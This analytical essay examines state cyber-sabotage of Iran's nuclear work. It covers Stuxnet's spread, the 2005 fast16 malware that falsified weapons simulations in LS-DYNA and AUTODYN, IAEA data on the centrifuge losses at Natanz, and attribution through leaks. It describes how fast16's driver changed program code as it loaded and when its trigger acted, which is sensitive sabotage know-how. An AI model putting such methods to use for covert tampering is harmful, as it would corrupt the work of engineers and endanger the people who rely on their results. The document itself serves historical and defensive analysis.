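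His own explanation is that contractors who worked at Natanz connected the same laptops at other clients' sites, such as cement plants. Other contractors there picked up the worm and carried it further, and remote connections between company networks took it abroad. The worm reported infected computers to the attackers' servers, so the attackers could watch it spread and evidently accepted this.

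Each extra infection gave someone another chance to investigate. Suppose that one infected computer in 10,000 (an invented figure) leads an expert to examine the worm. With 100 infected computers, the chance that any expert does so is about 1 per cent. With 12,000 it is 70 per cent, and with 100,000 it is practically certain. The attackers had hidden the damage to the centrifuges at Natanz very carefully, but that did not stop a customer elsewhere in Iran from noticing that its computers kept crashing.

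### What the code cannot show

The lists inside the samples record Windows computers, not infected controllers. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used converters from Vacon or Fararo Paya, and officials close to the IAEA told them that the agency did not know which types were installed. If a cascade had too few converters from these two makers, the speed attack would never have started there. Iran could also have defeated the valve attack by accident. Langner notes that Iran changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades over time, and such changes would have made the attack useless.

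Analysts at first inferred the wrong order of events from the code. The later versions contained an incomplete copy of the valve attack, which Symantec judged unfinished in 2011. Langner also assumed for a time that the simpler speed attack had come first. Version 0.5 showed that the valve attack was complete by 2007 and that its makers later disabled it. McDonald and colleagues say that other versions existed which nobody has recovered, so the known sequence may still have gaps.

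The timers in the code limit how many speed attacks could have taken place. The first recorded infection by the June 2009 version was on 23 June. Even if the worm had reached a controller at Natanz that day, the 13-day wait would have delayed the first attack until about 6 July. With roughly 27 days between attacks, a cascade could have undergone about 13 before VirusBlokAda's report in June 2010, seven at high speed and six at low. The code alone does not show that any attack took place, but inspectors recorded the removal of about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, which makes it unlikely that there were none.

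## Analysis of code: fast16, which falsified scientific calculations

A program called fast16 altered the results of engineering simulations, so that people who had set up a calculation correctly got a wrong answer. Unlike Stuxnet, which damaged machines while their operators saw normal readings, it damaged no machines. SentinelLABS, the research group of the American security company SentinelOne, described it publicly in April 2026. A month later Symantec, which had also analysed Stuxnet, worked out which calculations fast16 changed.

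### Altering a program as it loads

fast16 had two main parts. A carrier program, which posed as an ordinary Windows service, spread from computer to computer and installed a driver, the kind of low-level software that Windows uses to handle disks and other devices. The driver placed itself between the disk and everything that read from it. When someone started a program, the driver could alter the code on its way into memory, so the file on the disk did not need to change.

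fast16 left nearly all programs alone. It considered only those with a mark left by Intel's compiler (the tool that turns source code into machine code), and compared their code with 101 rules. Where it found matching sequences of instructions, it diverted the calculation through its own block of code.

Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, published independently within days of the SentinelLABS report, analysed this block, which is only 1,104 bytes long. The block waited until one quantity in the simulation had reached five times its starting value, then began to scale down a result according to a second quantity. While the second quantity was below a lower limit, the result did not change. Between the lower limit and an upper one, the scaling factor fell linearly from 1 to a chosen minimum, where it stayed above the upper limit. A gradual decline from the true value could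 pass for the behaviour of the material, whereas a sudden drop would have shown up as a step on a graph.

The carrier copied itself to other Windows computers through shared folders, but only to addresses on the local network. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Fountain (2026), in *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear*, that it spread so that an engineer who doubted a result and repeated the run on a second computer would get the same wrong answer. Staying on one network also helped keep fast16 secret, since it could not turn up at other companies' sites as Stuxnet did.

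### A very narrow trigger

SentinelLABS was at first unsure which programs fast16's makers meant to target. It ran the rules against a large collection of software from the period, and fewer than ten files matched two or more of them. The matches pointed to three products: LS-DYNA, an American package that simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, which Chinese engineers use to design buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese model of seas and rivers. The PKPM matches may well be accidental. Every dated PKPM file on the list is newer than fast16, the oldest by three months, so the makers cannot have worked from those files. An earlier edition might have contained the same code, however.

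Symantec confirmed that fast16 targeted LS-DYNA and found that it also targeted AUTODYN, a similar package. Kim Zetter reports in Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that there may be one more target, which Symantec could not identify.

Engineers use both packages for many innocent purposes, but fast16 acted only when the user had chosen one of a few mathematical models associated with high-explosive detonations, and only once the simulated material was denser than 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium's normal density is about 19, and Symantec says it can pass 30 only under the shock compression of an implosion weapon. Reversemode had already found the values 48 and 60 in fast16's settings, along with a reference value of 19, but could not tell what they measured. Symantec's report shows that 48 and 60 are densities, so the 19 is probably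 uranium's normal density.

A carmaker with infected computers would therefore have got correct results from every simulated crash. So would a weapons engineer who first tested the software on a textbook problem with a known answer, a common way to check that a simulation works.

### Would the results have looked like failure?

The first interpretation was more alarming than the later ones. SentinelLABS wrote that small, systematic errors could slow research, wear out engineered systems or even contribute to catastrophic damage. Vitaly Kamluk, who did much of the analysis, told Fountain and Beras in *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?* that he was thinking of civil engineers and the people whose lives depend on their calculations. Reversemode guessed that fast16 made a material look stronger than it was, so that whatever engineers built from it would fail early.

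David Albright, the physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, highly doubts that the false figures ever got into real equipment. He told Zetter that the engineers would have seen pressures that were too low, concluded that a sound design had failed, and kept trying to fix a problem that did not exist. They would have lost time, resources and morale. If fast16 lowered the correct values by only 1 to 5 per cent, he said, the graphs would probably not have looked unusual.

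That range is Albright's estimate of what would escape notice, but Symantec's figures show that the code could make much larger changes, some of which would have been hard to miss. In the LS-DYNA routine, the scaling factor falls from 100 per cent at the trigger density to 1 per cent at twice that density. This would lower the value by about 5 per cent (0.99 × 0.05) in a run that passes the trigger by 5 per cent, and by about 10 per cent in a run that passes it by 10 per cent. At 10 per cent past the trigger, the AUTODYN routines lower the value by about 6 to 27 per cent, depending on the version of the software. fast16 also contained a cruder routine that cut results to a tenth of their true value.

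The direction of the error is also less certain than Albright's account suggests. A simulation works in small steps, and the pressure it calculates in one step determines how strongly the material resists in the next. Suppose a program simulates someone pressing on a spring, and a saboteur makes it underestimate how hard the spring pushes back. The force reading will be too low, but the simulated spring will also be squashed further than a real one. Symantec saw this in its own test, where the altered simulation showed more compression than the correct one. The same run might therefore have looked like a failure to an engineer who judged it by pressure and a success to one who judged it by compression.

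Symantec leaves both possibilities open, along with a third, that the results simply looked odd. If they looked too good, a team might have built something that would not work, which is a narrower form of the early worry about real failures. Albright's version still seems more likely, partly because of what fast16's rules suggest about how its victims behaved.

### Ten versions, out of order

The 101 rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN. Zetter puts the number of supported versions at eight to ten. If the groups appear in the order the attackers added them, support for an older version came after support for a newer one. Symantec suggests that users had noticed something wrong, blamed the new software and gone back to the old version, and that the attackers then added support for it.

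There are more mundane explanations. The attackers may have learned late that a second team was still using the old version, or had trouble getting a copy to study. The rules may also not be in chronological order. But a saboteur who knew nothing about the users would have had little reason to prepare for ten particular builds. The AUTODYN routines also use different settings for different versions, which Symantec thinks may reflect the simulations users were running at each stage.

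So the attackers probably kept getting information from inside the programme. SentinelLABS and Symantec describe how fast16 tracked new network connections to spread, but they don't describe any function that would have reported software versions back to its makers. The information may have come from a person, separate spying software or purchase records.

The groups also imply that fast16 is older than its one known sample. Its makers finished that sample on 30 August 2005, and it already supported every version on the list. Unless they wrote all the rules at once, earlier editions must have existed, and one of them may have been falsifying results before that date.

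### Who wrote it, and against whom

The main clue to who wrote fast16 comes from the Shadow Brokers, a group that published tools stolen from the NSA. In April 2017 it released a list of driver names with instructions for NSA hackers who found someone else's software on a computer they had broken into. For some entries the advice was to pull back. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". The NSA therefore knew of fast16 years before any outside researcher did, and apparently did not regard it as an enemy's. This evidence fits an American program and an ally's equally well.

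The other technical evidence is weaker. SentinelLABS found markers from an old Unix system for tracking changes to source code, which it took as a sign of experienced engineers from a government or military setting. Kamluk thought fast16's design resembled Stuxnet's, but the two programs share no code. The CIA and the NSA declined to comment to NPR, and the Israeli military did not reply.

Albright bases the case for Iran as the target on the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium. Talks between Iran and the European Union broke down in early August 2005, a few weeks before the build date. Albright also says that academic publications show that both packages were in use in Iran at the time. SentinelLABS pointed to published reports on Iranian use of LS-DYNA. In one review of this kind, the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) argues that many recent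 Iranian studies disregard the 2015 nuclear deal's ban on simulating nuclear explosives. However, recent studies are weak evidence of who was running such simulations in 2005.

A more serious difficulty is that American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003. If so, fast16 may have had few victims left. Albright believes research continued on a much smaller scale, with computer simulations instead of physical tests, and Israeli and German intelligence thought Iran had revived the programme in 2005. The attackers would have acted on what they believed at the time. The LS-DYNA file that SentinelLABS matched dates from 24 October 2003. If it is one of the targeted builds, the attackers expected somebody to be running simulations after that date.

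North Korea is the main alternative to Iran, and Albright does not exclude it or Syria. The focus on uranium counts somewhat against North Korea, whose first nuclear test, in 2006, probably used plutonium. Guerrero-Saade argues that nobody has heard of such sabotage in that period against anyone but Iran, but this is a poor argument because fast16 itself was unknown until recently.

Iran is the most likely target, and the United States or a close ally is the most likely author. But each judgement partly depends on the other. Analysts suspect the United States or Israel partly because the target appears to be Iranian, and they suspect an Iranian target partly because the NSA knew about fast16.

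### A Chinese reading

Antiy, a Chinese security company, accepts the technical analysis of fast16 but attacks SentinelOne's reasons for publishing it. Antiy's *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* treats fast16 as an American operation and argues that SentinelOne revealed it in April 2026, amid tension between the United States and Iran, to intimidate Iran. Antiy points to SentinelOne's government contracts and to executives who move between the company and official posts. It also criticises SentinelOne's report for mentioning Iran's alleged violations of the nuclear deal without addressing whether the sabotage was lawful.

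Antiy has its own interests, since it says SentinelOne has criticised it by name. It offers no evidence that anyone in government chose the date, and the motive for publishing does not affect what the code does, which Symantec checked separately. Revealing an operation can still intimidate its target, regardless of intent. Zetter, who does not share Antiy's politics, also wrote that the disclosure reminds Iran's engineers that nothing in their programme is safe from digital sabotage.

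Antiy rightly objects to the claim that fast16 came five years before Stuxnet. SentinelLABS measured from fast16's build date to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. The first known appearance of Stuxnet's early version was in November 2007, a little over two years after fast16 was built. Stuxnet's server addresses were registered in November 2005, about nine weeks after the build, so the two projects were probably under way at the same time.

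Antiy was less reliable on the sabotage itself, because it wrote before Symantec's findings. It described changes beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit that might bring down bridges and dams years later. Symantec found far larger changes, in calculations unrelated to bridges.

### From 2005 to 2026

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June to 30 August 2005 | Makers build the known components | Build dates |
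| 10 October 2016 | A security vendor first sees the driver | Malware database |
| April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish the list that names fast16 | Public leak |
| 2019 | Guerrero-Saade finds the sample | His account |
| April 2026 | SentinelLABS publishes its analysis | Public report |
| May 2026 | Symantec identifies the calculations | Public report |

Programmers can fake build dates, and fast16's makers disguised the dates of the files it installed, but other details support 2005. The carrier was meant for Windows 2000 and XP, and the driver does not run on Windows 7, released in 2009, or later versions.

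Accounts conflict on when a copy first reached VirusTotal, the public scanning service. Zetter dates the upload to October 2017, six months after the leak. Antiy says 2016, and SentinelLABS wrote in April 2026 that the carrier had arrived nearly a decade earlier. MalwareBazaar (2026), a public database of malicious files, supports 2016, since it lists one vendor as first seeing the driver on 10 October that year. The carrier and the driver are separate files and could have been uploaded at different times, but a mistaken year is the simpler explanation for the conflict.

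The year matters because an upload in 2016 cannot have been a response to the published list. Zetter suggests that one of the Shadow Brokers may have uploaded the file. This is possible in either year, since the group had appeared by August 2016. The uploader could also have been a victim who found a strange driver on an old computer. Any record VirusTotal still has of the uploader's account or country would be the best available clue to whether anyone on the target's side ever found fast16.

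Guerrero-Saade was stuck on the sample for years. Zetter writes that he and Kamluk then used AI to determine what it did. In Fountain and Beras's account, Guerrero-Saade asked Kamluk to test whether AI models could solve the problem that had defeated him. Kamluk decided he needed to know the answer first, so he spent about two weeks working it out by hand, then had the models check his work. Their findings matched his before anyone else had seen his work. Neither he nor the models had yet identified which calculations fast16 falsified. Identifying them required an old copy of LS-DYNA and people who understood nuclear physics. The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026) reported Symantec's answer on 18 May.

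No public evidence shows how much delay fast16 caused or whether any victims found it. The NSA's list and the many supported versions strongly suggest, but don't prove, that it was used against a real target.

### Checking on a clean computer

Unlike a mechanical failure, a false result leaves no broken part for an engineer to cut open, and the engineer has many reasons to suspect the design before the arithmetic. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zetter that in 2005 people still mostly trusted computers.

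SentinelLABS points out that repeating the calculation on a separate system would have defeated the sabotage. That system had to be beyond fast16's reach. Two infected computers would give matching results whether the design was bad or the software was falsifying results, so a match would not show which was true. A computer that had never joined the network and had a fresh copy of the software would have given the correct answer, as would one with a different operating system, because the driver worked only on Windows.

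Some computers on the same network might have stayed clean by accident and so could have exposed the false results. Before spreading to a computer, fast16 checked for traces of 18 security products and did not install itself if it found one, unless its operators had overridden the check. Suppose that one computer in five at a site had such a product. An engineer who repeated a run from an infected computer on three others, chosen at random, would have had a 49 per cent chance of using at least one clean machine (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). But if only one of the four computers gave a different answer, the engineer would probably have concluded that the clean one was faulty.

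An expert could also have caught the fraud on an infected computer. Symantec notes that fast16 changed single values but not the others that depend on them, so the results might have been inconsistent. Someone who recalculated the pressure by hand from the simulated density could have found the mismatch. But a secret weapons team, like a black-market buyer with a suspect part, could hardly have asked the maker for help.

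The team also would not have had to repeat all its work, because fast16 interfered systematically with runs that met its conditions. Repeating one such run on a clean computer would probably have exposed a difference. The engineers would still have had to find out which result was wrong, but they would have had a reason to stop blaming the design.

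## Inspection data: how much Stuxnet delayed Iran

IAEA inspectors had been visiting the enrichment plant at Natanz for more than two years when Stuxnet's makers built its first known self-spreading version in June 2009. The agency's quarterly reports are the best independent record of what happened to the centrifuges, and the main estimates of the damage all rely on them. Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, which suggests the worm did serious harm, but the plant's monthly output of enriched uranium rose by about half over the following year.

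### What the inspectors counted

Every quarter, inspectors counted the centrifuges Iran had installed and the cascades it was feeding with uranium hexafluoride gas. They listed other cascades as "under vacuum", which usually means the rotors were spinning without gas. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010) gives 8,610 centrifuges installed in late January 2010, of which 3,772 were enriching. Inspectors had also made 35 unannounced visits since March 2007, and cameras recorded activity between visits.

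The agency measured output in kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, about two-thirds of which is uranium. Inspectors checked the plant's whole inventory once a year. Between checks they weighed the cylinders Iran had filled, but some product was still in cold traps, chilled vessels that freeze the gas before it reaches the cylinders. In the ten weeks to 29 January 2010, Iran put 159 kg into cylinders and estimated that it had made 257 kg. Such estimates were fairly reliable by then. In *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program*, Albright and Walrond (2010) compared Iran's figure of 924 kg for roughly the previous year with the inspectors' figure of 969 kg for a slightly longer period.

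The inspectors could not see why a centrifuge had stopped, and Iran did not have to tell them. Iran also did not let them look closely enough at the control equipment to identify it, according to an official who spoke to Albright and colleagues. In November 2010 the IAEA (2010) reported 4,816 centrifuges in the cascades that were enriching, but warned that some might not be receiving gas, so the figure is only an upper limit on the number working.

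The number of installed centrifuges could also fail to reflect problems. It fell by less than 1 per cent, from 8,692 on 2 November 2009 to 8,610 in late January 2010. By then Iran had disconnected an unstated number of centrifuges in 11 cascades, and the total of 8,610 only adds up if the inspectors still counted those cascades as complete.

### The thousand removed centrifuges

Most of the problems were in module A26, the second of three modules that Iran had installed in one of the plant's two cascade halls. Its 18 cascades held 2,952 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues compiled the module's history from the IAEA's quarterly reports, and IAEA (2010) describes its status in late August 2010.

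| Date | Cascades enriching | Under vacuum | Disconnected or not under vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, the equivalent of six cascades, and inferred that the machines had broken. The timing fits Stuxnet's attack on the rotors' speed, which could not have started before about 6 July 2009.

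Albright and colleagues considered bad manufacturing as an alternative to Stuxnet. Module A24, which Iran had built first, ran fairly well, and it would be unusual for a manufacturer's second batch to be worse than its first. Poor parts also would not explain why the machines in A26 ran for months before failing. But the worm's apparent failure to damage A24 needs explaining too. Albright and colleagues suggested that A24 might have had different control equipment, or that Iran had replaced its broken machines quickly. They also warned that safety systems outside the worm's control might have emptied the gas from the centrifuges and saved many of them. They called Stuxnet "a reasonable explanation" for the damage but left the question open.

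*Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011), which drew on diplomats who knew the agency's records, reported that Iran dismantled more than 10 per cent of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges in about six months, then brought in hundreds of new ones. Cameras recorded the removals, and inspectors watched "in amazement" as workers hauled away crate after crate of broken equipment.

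The worm probably broke fewer machines than Iran removed. At the usual failure rate of up to 10 per cent a year, Iran might have had to replace as many as 450 in those six months even without the worm. Iran also emptied one cascade in module A28 and was emptying another, although neither had ever contained uranium gas or, by the inspectors' counts, been under vacuum. Their rotors were probably not spinning, so Stuxnet is unlikely to have broken them. Iran may have wanted these centrifuges as spares for A26. Albright and Walrond, writing before anyone had reported the worm, thought Iran might be moving some centrifuges to another site.

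### Noticing a fault without finding its cause

The plant's managers could not have mistaken a thousand extra failures in three months for bad luck. If 9,000 machines fail at 10 per cent a year, about 75 break in an average month. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 9, so nearly every month would bring between 57 and 93. Over three months the managers would expect 225 failures, give or take 15. The extra thousand would bring the total to 1,225.

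A crashing rotor can wreck its neighbours, so real failures are not independent. But even if centrifuges always broke in groups of ten, the variation over three months would be only about 47 centrifuges, and a thousand extra losses would still be more than 20 times that.

This arithmetic can show that something went wrong, but not whether the cause was a worm, a bad batch of parts or an inexperienced crew, since any of them might break a thousand centrifuges. The IR-1 already had a poor record. USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* (January 2011) cites an estimate that about 2,000 had broken since 2007, only half of them in this episode, and lists manufacturing and assembly problems as other possible causes. The Iran Times reports that the Institute for Science and International Security later found the IR-1's performance faltering again and blamed its design.

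Outsiders noticed the fault months before they knew of the worm. Warrick and Kessler's *Technical setbacks cause Iran to falter in push to enrich uranium* described the equipment failures in February 2010. A draft study by the Institute for Science and International Security, summarised in Ploughshares' *Iranian Technical Difficulties Raise Questions About Enrichment Capabilities*, found that the plant had performed so badly that sabotage could not be ruled out. The institute knew that someone had sabotaged Iran's equipment before, but it could not tell from the inspection figures whether this had happened again. In July, after VirusBlokAda had reported the worm but before anyone had linked it to centrifuges, the institute's *What is Iran's competence in operating centrifuges?* still said only that sabotage had "possibly" contributed.

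The operators seem to have known no more than the inspectors. Aanonsen (2025) writes in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, following the journalist David Sanger, that the management at Natanz blamed human error. In February 2011 the institute judged that the Iranians were "unlikely to know what caused the breakage", according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). Both are outsiders' accounts of what Iranians believed, and Sanger relied partly on American officials who had worked on the operation. But they fit Kim Zetter's account, in which technicians were as puzzled as the inspectors.

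On 16 November 2010 no cascade in Iran's main plant was enriching, but about a week later 28 were working again (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010, *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*). Iran gave no reason. Langner had published his finding about the replayed sensor readings the day before inspectors recorded the halt, and within two weeks both the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation and its president had spoken publicly of hostile software. The operators may have stopped the plant to clean their computers. If so, they had recognised the sabotage within about 16 months of the earliest date the speed attack could have begun. However, the Associated Press reported serious fluctuations in the centrifuges at the time, so the operators may have been dealing with another breakdown.

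### The case against a setback

In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued that the evidence of damage was "circumstantial and inconclusive". She considered the annual inventories the most credible information about Iran's programme. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she found that the plant's performance had improved every year, including when Stuxnet was supposedly destroying centrifuges.

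The inventories support her view on output. The first figure below comes from the IAEA (2009) and the others from its 2010 reports. The monthly averages are calculated from the totals.

| Inventory date | Total produced since February 2007 | Monthly average since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2008 | 839 kg | about 40 kg |
| 22 November 2009 | 1,808 kg | about 80 kg |
| 17 October 2010 | 3,135 kg | about 123 kg |

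Output could rise while Iran was removing centrifuges because the machines it removed were not producing anything. Twelve of the 18 cascades in A26 were not enriching on 2 November 2009, and Iran disconnected centrifuges in 11 of them. Meanwhile, the cascades that kept running did better. Albright and Walrond calculated that the average machine's separative work, the standard measure of how much enrichment it does, rose from about 0.6 to 0.9 units a year. They cautioned that one good quarter did not prove a lasting improvement, but the next annual inventory confirmed that output had stayed high.

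Barzashka also argued that Stuxnet had been "of net benefit to Iran", if Iran wanted a bomb, because the attack made Iran guard its plants better and the world's belief in a major setback left Iran "to progress quietly". The first point is reasonable, although the benefit came from discovering the worm, not from the damage. The second is weaker, because the IAEA kept reporting Iran's output. In March 2010 Albright and Walrond publicly warned that Natanz could turn its low-enriched uranium into enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in six months or less.

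HuffPost UK's *Stuxnet Virus May Have Improved Iran's Ability To Enrich Uranium* quotes another of Barzashka's arguments, that Iran began enriching uranium to 20 per cent in February 2010. Iran did this in a separate pilot plant, at first with a single cascade, so losing 1,000 centrifuges in the main plant would not have prevented it. The article also quotes Malcolm Rifkind, a former British foreign secretary, who insisted that Stuxnet had significantly slowed enrichment.

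In a 2013 study of the worm, the political scientist Jon Lindsay drew on the IAEA's reports and the institute's analyses and concluded that it had produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate". The Cato Institute, an American think tank, quoted this passage in an article and added that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013. The 839 kg was everything the plant had produced since it opened, not what it had in stock. Such a running total grows even in a bad year. At a steady 80 kg a month, it would have reached nearly 5,000 kg by early 2013, so the tenfold growth shows that Iran expanded production but not that the attack had no effect.

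The same article suggests that the cyberattacks spurred Iran to produce more. This is unlikely, because output was already rising by January 2010, when the operators apparently did not know they were under attack.

### What Natanz would have produced without the worm

Barzashka conceded that "perhaps growth could have occurred at an even faster rate". The dispute depends on this counterfactual, because a plant can produce more every year and still produce less than it would have without the sabotage.

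Iran produced 1,327 kg in the 10.8 months between the inventories of November 2009 and October 2010. The delay can be estimated by assuming that without Stuxnet Iran would have run more cascades during that time, and that each extra centrifuge would have produced 0.0313 kg a month, the average that Albright, Stricker and Walrond give for the summer of 2010. The delay is then the difference between 10.8 months and the time the larger plant would have needed to produce the same amount.

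| Extra cascades running without the worm | Monthly output | Time to produce 1,327 kg | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 123 kg | 10.8 months | None |
| Six in A26, as in June 2009 | 154 kg | 8.6 months | 2.2 months |
| The remaining 12 in A26 | 184 kg | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |
| The remaining 12 in A26 and all 18 in A28 | 277 kg | 4.8 months | 6.0 months |

Barzashka's reading is closest to the first row. The second row assumes only that A26 would have kept working as well as it had in June 2009, and seems the fairest starting point if the worm caused the decline. The last row is a generous estimate of the attackers' effect, because Iran had not yet started up A28 and the IR-1 centrifuges might have malfunctioned there too.

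The institute's position was closer to Barzashka's than their argument suggests. In February 2011, according to Dawn, it wrote that the attack had delayed the plant's expansion but did not "even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. The number of working cascades, however, took more than a year to recover. The plant had about 30 cascades enriching in June 2009 and 29 in early November 2010, and the IAEA (2011) counted 31 on 20 February 2011. Iran still produced more uranium throughout this period because it got more out of each machine.

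Using 2008 or 2009 as a normal year is also a problem. The valve attack was apparently active by late 2007, when Iran was still setting up its first module, as the Institute for Science and International Security noted. If that attack worked, it had already reduced output in those years, and part of the 2010 rise was a recovery from sabotage. The usual 10 per cent failure rate might also include machines that the valve attack had broken. No inspection figures for large-scale enrichment at Natanz are certain to come from an undisturbed plant.

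### Months or years

Early estimates of the delay were much higher. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, said Stuxnet might have set back Iran's progress towards a weapon by five years or more. The Cato Institute contrasts initial estimates of three to five years with later ones of a few months. Israeli officials disagreed about Iran's progress. In January 2011 the departing head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, said Iran might not have a nuclear weapon before 2015. The new head of military intelligence then said that sanctions had not held up the programme and that Iran could produce bombs within two years.

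The loss of 1,000 centrifuges could not by itself have delayed Iran by years. The plant had 5,537 centrifuges installed on 1 February 2009 and 8,692 nine months later. At that pace, about 350 a month, Iran could replace 1,000 in about three months. A delay of years would have required repeated losses, a shortage of parts or engineers too worried to run their machines. The institute argued that the breakages used up a limited supply of centrifuges, but any shortage did not prevent a large expansion. Natanz had about 12,500 of the older machines by February 2013, according to Naharnet's *IAEA Says Iran Installing New Nuclear Equipment, U.S. Says Such Step 'Provocative'* (2013).

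The significance of the delay also depends on what Iran was trying to make. Albright and Walrond pointed out that a bomb needs far less enrichment capacity than a regular supply of fuel for power stations. Losing a ninth of its centrifuges might therefore have set back a commercial fuel programme without much affecting how soon Iran could make a bomb. By early 2011 Iran already had enough low-enriched uranium for one or two bombs, if it enriched it further. The Mossad chief's date also depended on whether Iran's leaders would decide to build a weapon and how quickly its engineers could design one, which inspectors could not measure at Natanz.

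Even an agreed number of months would not settle whether the operation succeeded. Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* argues that an assessment must consider an operation's value as well as its cost to both sides. A two-month delay might have been worth a great deal to Washington if it persuaded Israel not to bomb Natanz, which is how Kamiński judged the campaign. It was worth less as extra time for diplomacy, because talks with Iran in Geneva in December 2010 and Istanbul in January 2011 failed to narrow the differences, and Iran did not agree to freeze parts of its programme until November 2013.

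## Leaks and unnamed officials: naming the author of hidden sabotage

By the end of 2010 analysts knew roughly what Stuxnet did and which plant its makers wanted to damage, but they could not tell from the code or the inspectors' counts who had made it. The suspects were the United States and Israel. In 2012 officials who had worked on the operation confirmed this suspicion to a reporter who agreed not to name them, but neither government has openly confirmed it.

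### Inference from motive and skill

In 2010 Schneier wrote that nobody knew who had made Stuxnet or why, although it did not behave like a criminal's worm. It did not steal credit card numbers or gather infected computers into a network that its maker could rent out.

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, set out what an investigator could infer from there. The makers needed details about Natanz that few people had, and they must have tested the worm on IR-1 centrifuges, which are expensive and hard to obtain. Few governments and no private group could have managed that. Richard Clarke, a former American counter-terrorism official, thought the worm checked its target so carefully that it seemed "governed by a team of Washington lawyers".

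The United States and Israel both wanted to stop Iran's nuclear programme, so motive narrowed the list of suspects further but could not distinguish between the two allies. In March 2011 Langner said publicly that the United States was the leading force behind Stuxnet, while others suspected Israel.

### Attribution as a process

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three layers, and argue that people are wrong to treat it as a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. Technical analysts ask how the intruder got in and what the program did. Operational analysts use those findings and other information to work out what kind of attacker could have prepared the operation, and whether it had inside help. Senior officials make the strategic judgment of who was responsible, why, and whether the evidence is good enough to act on. The answers usually become less certain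 from one layer to the next, because code can show how an intruder entered a network but rarely shows why.

Technical clues also differ in how easily an attacker can fake them. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the officers' servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. A careful impostor could imitate that pattern, but rare code is harder to imitate. Researchers were reasonably sure that Stuxnet's makers also wrote a spying program called Duqu, because the two share code that was not widely available. The shared code links the programs but does not identify their makers.

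Governments can draw on much more than code to identify an attacker. In 1998 American investigators found that someone was stealing data from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities. They started with computer records, then added intercepted communications and human sources, and checked old satellite pictures to see whether suspect buildings had acquired new communications equipment. They attributed the thefts to Russia with reasonable confidence. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty.

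### Olympic Games

The fullest account of Stuxnet's origins is the *New York Times* article *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012). Over 18 months, Sanger interviewed current and former American, European and Israeli officials, none of whom let him use their names.

In Sanger's account, the operation began in 2006 under the code name Olympic Games. President George W. Bush had few good options against Iran, and some of his advisers wanted him to consider air strikes. General James Cartwright, of the command responsible for many of America's nuclear forces, joined intelligence officials in proposing an attack on the computers that controlled the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. A program called a "beacon" first mapped the plant's control system and sent the map back to the NSA. The NSA and Unit 8200, its Israeli military counterpart, then wrote the worm together.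 The Israelis knew a great deal about Natanz, and American officials hoped that close involvement would persuade them not to bomb it.

To test the worm, the Americans borrowed centrifuges of the same basic design as those Libya had surrendered. They divided the tests among several national laboratories so that even trusted staff would not guess the purpose. Eventually they spread the wreckage of a centrifuge on a table in the White House. Spies and unwitting workers carried the worm into Natanz, at first on memory sticks. The attacks started in 2008, and Barack Obama continued them when he took office.

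Dale Peterson's *NY Times Stuxnet Article* (2012), a control-system specialist's commentary, found Sanger's account plausible but pointed out that it offered no named source, document or other hard evidence. Peterson added that he would have written something very similar if asked to guess. The account's agreement with the suspicions of 2010 therefore supports it only weakly. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) records that *The Washington Post* also reported a joint operation that week, again citing officials, but the two newspapers may have spoken to some of the same people.

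The date Sanger's sources gave for the first attacks, 2008, is more persuasive. Symantec did not describe a version that old until eight months after he published, so the sources probably knew something that nobody could yet have learned from the published code. They were less accurate about how the early attacks worked. Sanger describes centrifuges spinning out of control, but the early version closed valves.

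Other parts of the account conflict with better evidence:

- *The thousand centrifuges.* Sanger writes that a new version brought down almost 1,000 machines within about a week of a White House meeting in the summer of 2010. A teaching case by D'Ascanio (2015) reprints his article beside the report by Albright and colleagues, who used the inspectors' counts to date the loss to late 2009 or early 2010.
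- *The wreckage.* Sanger places the demonstration towards the end of Bush's presidency, before the worm was ready to use. Zetter Zero Day says that Bush saw the results of a successful test in early 2006. An early version was in circulation by November 2007, so 2006 fits better, unless there were two demonstrations.
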